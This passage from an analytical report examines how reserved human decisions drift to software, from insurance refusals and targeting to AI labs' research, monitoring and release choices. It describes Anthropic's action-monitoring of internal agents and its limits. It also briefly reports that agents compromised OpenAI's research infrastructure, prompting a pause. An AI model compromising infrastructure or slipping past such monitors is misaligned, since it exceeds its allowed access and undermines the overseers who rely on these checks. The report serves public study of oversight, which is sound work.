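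The researchers had picked moments when the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If we take both results at face value, more than about two-thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be wrong turns before she did better by always following the newer model than by trusting herself. For now, Claude's suggestions seem most useful to someone who can tell when she is stuck.

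In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, directing research might come to mean choosing a question and how to score the answers, while software makes all the choices in between.

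Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so someone has to sort them. Suppose a team asked Claude to cut 200 proposed experiments to five for a meeting. The team would still make the final choice, but Claude would have done about 70% of the narrowing, measured in successive halvings as for an officer choosing from a target list. Anthropic hasn't published how its teams sort their ideas, which would be better evidence of who sets priorities than the share of code Claude writes.

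### Safety judgments and pauses

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, monitoring software checks each action before the agent takes it. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

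People could not check every decision, since a billion decisions at ten seconds each would occupy more than 17,000 full-time staff for a month. Reviewers can read 50 cases a week carefully, so they should not face the overload that made insurance doctors' signatures a formality. But software chooses the 50, and if it misses some kind of problem, the reviewers may never see an example.

Reading a random selection of unflagged transcripts would help. If one in 100 contained a problem the software had missed, a reviewer who read 50 a week and recognised such problems would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one within four weeks.

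OpenAI's actions last summer are better evidence that people hold real authority over whether to pause. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with heavier restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one form of training on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on its new Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking capabilities.

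In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The managers' decision took effect, but it changed which models the company worked on much more than how much training it did, so the effect of a company's power to pause depends on what the pause covers.

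### The evidence behind a release

Companies decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing what it can do, and capable models are making some of those tests useless. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the overall risk there was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers.

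METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The model had already done so well on most of the autonomy tests that they no longer showed its limits.

The survey in one sense returned the judgment to people, but it had only 16 respondents, all employed by the company that wanted to release the model. One changed answer would move the result by six percentage points. Anthropic cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. That error would make the model look more capable than it is and so favour caution. Commercial interest would bias answers the other way, and the survey is too small to show which effect was larger.

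Models also supply part of the evidence about other models. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude's coding agent succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, and that a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. OpenAI used an AI classifier for a similar measurement and found that in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

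At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers have become a bottleneck and need the help. But related models now write code, review it and grade the results, so they may all miss the same mistake. Having people or another company's model re-grade a sample would make the checks more independent.

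Outside evaluators can provide a more independent check, depending on what they are allowed to see and publish. In May METR published two versions of its review of the February Risk Report. One was based on the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's changes to the public text. METR recommended that readers use the first. In September Anthropic announced plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of AI-led research.

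### Users who stop approving each step

Customers of these companies face a smaller version of the same choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, a coding agent that asks its user to approve each action unless the user switches to automatic approval. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

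Some of this change may have little to do with growing trust. People may need time to discover the setting and adjust it to their taste. The most experienced group also consisted of very heavy users, who may have been willing to delegate from the start. Reaching 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February required an average of about five a day.

The same users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Beginners, with around ten sessions, stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. For weapons, the first kind of supervision is called being "in the loop" and the second being "on the loop".

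Switching to automatic approval can be reasonable. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and the user needs ten seconds to check each one, or 33 minutes in total. If the agent makes one mistake per session, which tests reveal and the user can fix in ten minutes, checking everything takes longer than fixing the mistake. But if one action in 10,000 permanently destroys 40 hours of work, the expected loss is 48 minutes per session, and checking becomes worthwhile. Checking only the irreversible actions would be better still. In a separate sample of about a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the user would have to approve only one or two of the 200.

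Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene, rather than require a human to approve every action. The company benefits from this view because it sells the agent, but the insurance cases also support it, since the doctors who signed refusals in batches had approved each one.

However, the evidence comes overwhelmingly from programming, where users can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that people may find it much harder to verify an agent's output in law, medicine or finance. In the sample of business use, humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, and both figures are upper bounds.

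Even an attentive user may be choosing from a list that the agent wrote. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Asking is better than guessing, and a programmer who knows the project can propose another approach, but one who has approved the agent's work for months without reading it closely may not know what else was possible.

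### A pledge Anthropic dropped openly

Anthropic has also rewritten one of its commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle the dangers of increasingly capable models. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

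This change was public. Journalists reported it, and critics could compare the two versions. The rewrite gave Anthropic's executives more freedom over whether to pause and transferred no decisions to AI. But that freedom makes the decision depend more on the evidence they receive about each model's risks, and models now help produce that evidence.

Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would change which developer leads without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it says the means of verifying this do not yet exist, so nobody can currently meet the condition.

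Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adds a duty to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and Anthropic says it will work towards public outside review of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which matters only if someone establishes that the company has crossed it.

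In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an investigation inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

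Her reading does not bind Anthropic, which applies its own policy, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether she is right. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what it meant.

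## What the cases share, where they differ and what has slowed the shift

The evidence for the eight cases is uneven, so the table rates it separately. The judgment on German credit scores and Detroit's settlement on face recognition are public, but outsiders see much less of how AI companies choose their research and almost nothing of how nuclear warning centres use software.

| Reserved decision | What stayed human | What moved | Main mechanism | Evidence that authority moved | What reversed or slowed it |
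|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions about a person, such as loans (Europe); New York only sets conditions on hiring tools | Confirming the result | Scoring and sorting applicants | Narrow definitions | Good for credit scores, thin for hiring | The CJEU's 2023 ruling on scores |
| Refusing medical care | A doctor's signature | Judging the individual patient's need | Overloaded review, staff targets | Strong, from internal records, though no court has ruled | Lawsuits and new state laws, with effects still unknown |
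| Choosing military targets | Approving each target | Finding and ranking targets | Framed options | Moderate, from anonymous officers whose account Israel disputes | Nothing clear |
| Firing a weapon | Activating and supervising it | Selecting and engaging each target | Exceptions for speed | Strong for the Patriot in 2003, thin for today | A 2005 panel urged more operator control; Congress now gets waiver reports |
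| Launching a nuclear weapon | The president's order | No known transfer, but newer commitments cover fewer steps | Upstream automation | Weak, because most records are secret | Bills still before Congress |
| Arresting a suspect | The detective's and judge's decisions | Picking the suspect, which also shapes what witnesses say | Upstream automation | Strong for single cases, no national rate | Detroit's 2024 settlement |
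| Renewing prescriptions (Utah); acting on camera alerts (France) | Doctors' checks; operators' responses | Little so far in Utah; some of the operators' attention in France | Pilots that continue | Clear on the terms, thin on practice | France's first trial lapsed, then Parliament revived it |
| Setting research priorities and releasing AI models | Choosing projects, releases and pauses | Coding, experiments and some of the testing | Upstream automation | Mixed, mostly the companies' own figures | OpenAI's managers paused some work in 2026 |

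A person still takes the last formal step in every case except weapons in automatic mode and the later phases of Utah's pilot. The software entered at earlier stages that the rules hardly mention.

### Where the cases differ

A real shortage of time explains only some of these cases. A Patriot crew has seconds to decide and a president may have ten minutes, and more staff would not give either of them longer. An insurer that reviews a claim after treatment is under no such pressure. In other cases, the people in charge created the hurry and could have removed it. Cigna's doctors signed quickly because the company had arranged the work that way, and Israeli officers said their superiors shouted at them for more targets.

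The number of decisions varies even more. Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 refusals in two months, Detroit's police ran nine face recognition searches in 2025, and no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. Frequent decisions leave less time for each case but more records to check than rare ones do.

Often one party gains from a quick decision and another suffers if it is wrong. An insurer keeps the money when it refuses care that a patient needed. Automatic defences protect a warship's crew, while the passengers of a passing airliner bear part of the risk. In Utah's pilot, the interests are closer because the patient who gets a faster renewal also takes the drug, although Doctronic earns money from the service too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, whether it is safe to let real authority go depends on how far these interests diverge, and a faster machine does not bring them closer.

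Loan applicants, patients and people under arrest can contest the decisions made about them, but someone killed in an air strike cannot. Appeals also have limits, and few patients use them. Ji adds that a right to challenge an automated decision usually applies only after the institution has decided what to predict. A patient can argue that she needs more than 15 days in a nursing home, for example, but she can hardly argue that her insurer should stop predicting how long patients will stay.

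The table's two clear reversals, the credit score ruling and Detroit's settlement, each began when one person contested a decision about themselves. Both people could go to court and had a record to cite. This suggests that the chance of correction depends heavily on whether people know they have been harmed and can make the other side produce its files. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and an organisation that corrected itself quietly would leave less trace.

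### How the mechanisms combine

A shortlist can overload the person who reviews it. If a military staff prepares ten target folders a day by hand, an officer who reviews them over an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for each. Software that proposes 200 a day leaves her less than two and a half minutes, though nobody has told her to hurry. She will probably read the software's summary instead of the intelligence behind it, so she will find fewer reasons to reject anything. Her low override rate then looks like evidence that the software is reliable, and her superiors can cite it when they cut the number of reviewers. Utah's newer pilots formally allow a similar step. A company whose software diagnoses patients can reduce doctors' advance checks only after the software has agreed with the doctors at least 95% of the time. This rule makes sense only if the doctors examine the cases carefully,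 because otherwise the agreement may just show that they accepted the software's answers.

At Cigna the order was reversed, and cheaper review led to more refusals. A rule that made each review take longer would therefore have reduced the number of refusals as well as improving their quality.

Narrow definitions also affect which steps companies automate. If a rule covers only the final act, a company that wants to save money will automate the steps before it, where it has no duty to involve anyone. Software may then decide which cases a human sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that human oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Its experiment covered one task and one model and involved no reviewers, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure its effects.

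A reviewer who sees one case at a time can also miss a pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses a hiring system that transcribes and scores interviews, but transcribes some applicants less accurately than others. A recruiter who reads one garbled transcript may blame the connection, and only someone who compares hundreds will notice whose speech the software keeps garbling. The paper's framework lets the recruiter ignore the score and gives a second group of overseers the power to switch the scoring off.

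### How common the pattern is

These eight cases were examined because a shift was suspected, so they cannot show how often reserved decisions pass to AI. A hospital whose doctors read every file and overrule the software when it is wrong produces no leak or lawsuit. Bad cases may also be missing, since the public would know little about Cigna's system if reporters had not seen internal records.

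Eight hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate how often human review is nominal. A fairer estimate would start from a list of rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. A researcher could pick 20 of them at random and test the reviewers working under each. If review were nominal under five of the 20, the true share of policies with nominal review would probably be between 9% and 49%.

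Some of the shifts came from openly changing or waiving the rules, rather than from erosion. Britain replaced Article 22 by an act of Parliament, Anthropic published its new policy, and Utah put its exemption in a signed agreement. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine falls between open change and erosion. For nuclear launch the evidence concerns wording, and in France little real authority seems to have moved. The strongest examples of erosion are insurance refusals, face recognition arrests, the Patriot batteries of 2003 and, if the officers' account is right, Israel's target lists.

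Other shifts, such as automatic missile defence and faster prescription renewals, may have improved decisions. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) sees significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport, and finds it puzzling that lawmakers respond by requiring a human in the loop. Her objection is strongest where people agree on what a good result is and can measure it, and weaker for decisions such as an arrest or a refusal of care, where the person affected is also owed reasons and somebody who answers for them.

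### From frequent decisions to rare ones

Most of the evidence comes from decisions that people make often and can correct later, so the 90% figure from the hiring experiment is not a reliable guide to how generals would treat a missile alarm. Even for frequent, correctable decisions, the findings may not apply to real oversight work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the research on oversight as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, with little about the work overseers really do.

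Generals may take more care, because they know what a mistake would mean and no one profits from a false launch as an insurer profits from a refusal. In 1979 officers checked the sensors, and in 1983 Petrov doubted his screen. But the pilots in simulators were professionals too, and the Patriot crews were handling live missiles. High stakes did not protect people who had little time and had learned to trust the system.

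The arguments that apply best across the cases do not depend on human psychology. For example, when an event is rare, most alarms for it are false, and two sensors that run the same program can share its errors.

The usual ways of finding mistakes work poorly for a nuclear command, which has only exercises to audit. If a crew passed 30 exercises without wrongly accepting a false alarm, its true error rate could still be as high as 10%. It would take about 300 faultless exercises to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and crews may perform better in an exercise than in a real alert. For decisions like these, limiting what the software may do is safer than relying on people to catch its errors.

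### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Green, who also ran some of the experiments on risk scores for defendants, argues that people cannot do what most oversight rules require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He says the rules still reassure the public, which lets governments adopt faulty or controversial software without fixing it and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame when it does damage. His examples include police use of face recognition in Detroit and London.

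He would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support its plan for human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. Before starting its WISeR pilot, Medicare would have had to show that clinicians whose employers earn a share of the savings do overturn unjustified refusals. Something close to the public review happened in Milwaukee, where opposition led the police to give up face recognition, but officers had already been using it.

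Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts Green's institutional approach but doubts that the evidence supports a general verdict on human overseers. People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes, after seeing them make mistakes, too little, depending on the person and the task. Laux warns that testing works only where there is a benchmark. Everyone can agree to count injuries, but people disagree about what a fair decision is, so a written justification may create an illusion of certainty. He suggests borrowing from democracies, which design their institutions on the assumption that officials may fail. Agencies could rotate auditors, so that auditors don't depend on repeat business from the companies they audit, and have several people make a decision jointly. He concedes that rotation reduces expertise, because auditors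 need time to learn a system. Joint decisions have the same weakness as Detroit's extra signatures if everyone involved sees the same evidence.

The insurance cases offer an answer to Green that does not depend on how well reviewers perform. UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians would decide claims has allowed the lawsuit against it to continue, and state rules requiring a doctor's review gave Cigna's critics a standard to hold it to. So when a company neglects a duty, the duty can still help the people it was meant to protect, provided they find out and can sue. Without such duties, the companies could have defended their software as ordinary business practice.

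In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price object to the way lawmakers add people to automated systems, though they disagree among themselves about how much to automate. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees that software handles unusual cases badly and adds a person, assuming the pair will combine the strengths of each. But the pair has weaknesses of its own, such as a confusing display or a handover that comes too late.

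They mainly recommend that a rule state what the human is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of whoever is affected, taking the blame, keeping a job and simply slowing things down. The role determines what the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas someone who explains it only needs to understand it. Baum and Laux (2026) add that one person may have to approve some actions while monitoring others, and that designers should plan for this double role.

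These distinctions help to sort harmless shifts from harmful ones. An incoming missile isn't owed a human decision, so if the operator is there only to correct errors, a more accurate machine can take over with little loss. A defendant awaiting sentence may be owed a human judge even if software predicts reoffending better. Cigna's doctors had slowed decisions without anyone planning it, until signing off took them little effort.

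Crootof and colleagues also point to industries where regulators oversee the person and the machine together. American railway rules for automatic braking systems require designers to plan for operators' limited memory and attention, warn them in time to act, and tell them why the system acted. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines on control rooms are 563 pages long. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of regulation is expensive, depends on expert agencies, and developed in industries where failures kill people. It would be disproportionate for many hiring tools. An insurer's refusals seem a better candidate, and just recording how long the company expects a review to take would give investigators a figure to compare with 1.2 seconds.

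A neglected danger is that the reviewer becomes a scapegoat, as when a clinician is blamed for missing an error after being given 90 seconds per file. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in these arrangements are often outside the human's control and that British and European law should assign responsibility accordingly. TechDispatch (2025) warns organisations not to use human oversight as a way to have someone to blame when a system fails.

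### Remedies and the evidence for them

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's advice is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested directly, with mixed results for the accuracy of the final decisions. It may be more useful for measuring how much the software influences reviewers. If a reviewer first favoured paying 30 claims that the software wanted to refuse, and ended up refusing 28 of them, the record shows that the software in effect decided those 28. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer's first judgement differs from the software's advice. But the reviewer has to do the work that the software was meant to save, so an organisation with many cases could do this only for a random sample.

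Planting errors is a well-established research method for testing whether a reviewer would catch a mistake. Airports use a version of it on the job, with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners check. Choosing which errors to plant is hard. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of them pairs of different people whom commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some false matches, but fewer of those that had passed a stricter security setting. They also did better with some programs' mistakes than with others', though the four programs were about equally accurate.

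A stricter setting leaves fewer mistakes, but they are the hardest to catch. In nine million comparisons, software that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 makes about 9,000 mistakes, and software that wrongly matches one in a million makes about nine. Those nine pairs will be close lookalikes, which people also struggle to tell apart. Auditors should therefore plant errors that the same machine has made. The volunteers' results may overstate or understate how well people do at work. Edakoth and colleagues picked the hardest false matches at each setting, but nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, so the volunteers had much more reason for suspicion than a border guard who sees thousands of correct matches. They also never saw the software's verdict, which might have swayed them.

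The case for making advice as easy to reject as to accept is indirect. For example, nobody has shown that Catalan officials rarely change risk estimates because doing so takes an extra step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for documented reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and ensuring that overriding advice does not harm anyone's career. Written reasons can turn into boilerplate, especially if software drafts them, so making disagreement easier is probably better than making agreement slower. Incentives may matter more than forms. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) includes "fitting intentions" in its definition of effective oversight, but a case manager who could lose her job for departing from a prediction has a reason to follow it even when she disagrees.

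Caseload limits have mostly been proposed rather than adopted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If there is too little, the organisation should stop calling the step human approval and let the software act alone within fixed limits. This would at least be honest, and it would force managers to choose between providing enough review time and openly automating the decision, a choice they can avoid while reviewers work through an overloaded queue.

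Reviewers could also look at fewer cases more carefully. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) sets out a mathematical method for choosing which decisions to check, using a signal such as the AI's stated confidence. It aims to keep the share of errors that escape checking,

(expected unaudited errors) ÷ (expected total errors),

below a chosen limit while auditing as little as possible. With 100 errors and a limit of 10%, about ten would escape. The calculation treats every audited error as caught, however. If reviewers recognised only 60% of the errors put in front of them, another 36 would get through, for a total of 46. The guarantee also holds only approximately, with a margin that shrinks as decisions accumulate, so it suits insurance claims and is little use for launch warnings.

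The CJEU applied a trigger based on influence when it treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The ruling shows that a court can use such a test, but there are no measured results yet on whether these triggers change how lenders or others decide. Laux distinguishes overseers whose involvement could have changed an initial outcome from those who can only correct it afterwards. A legal trigger based on whether a human *could* have changed the outcome would be too weak, because a clerk who confirms every refusal could have changed any of them. It would have to depend on how often outcomes do change, and someone would have to audit closed files to find out.

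Expiry dates have worked as intended in one narrow sense, since France's camera trial stopped until its supporters won a public vote to restart it. An end date makes a government decide again whether to continue a trial, but the government can do so without waiting to learn whether the trial worked. The safeguard would be stronger if the law also named the results a trial must achieve before anyone can extend it.

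Reports of waivers are newer, and their effect is unknown. The U.S. Congress requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of the senior review for autonomous weapons. The requirement also covers any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the coming rewrite will not end it. A new directive could still reduce the number of reports by exempting more weapons from the review, since an exempt weapon needs no waiver.
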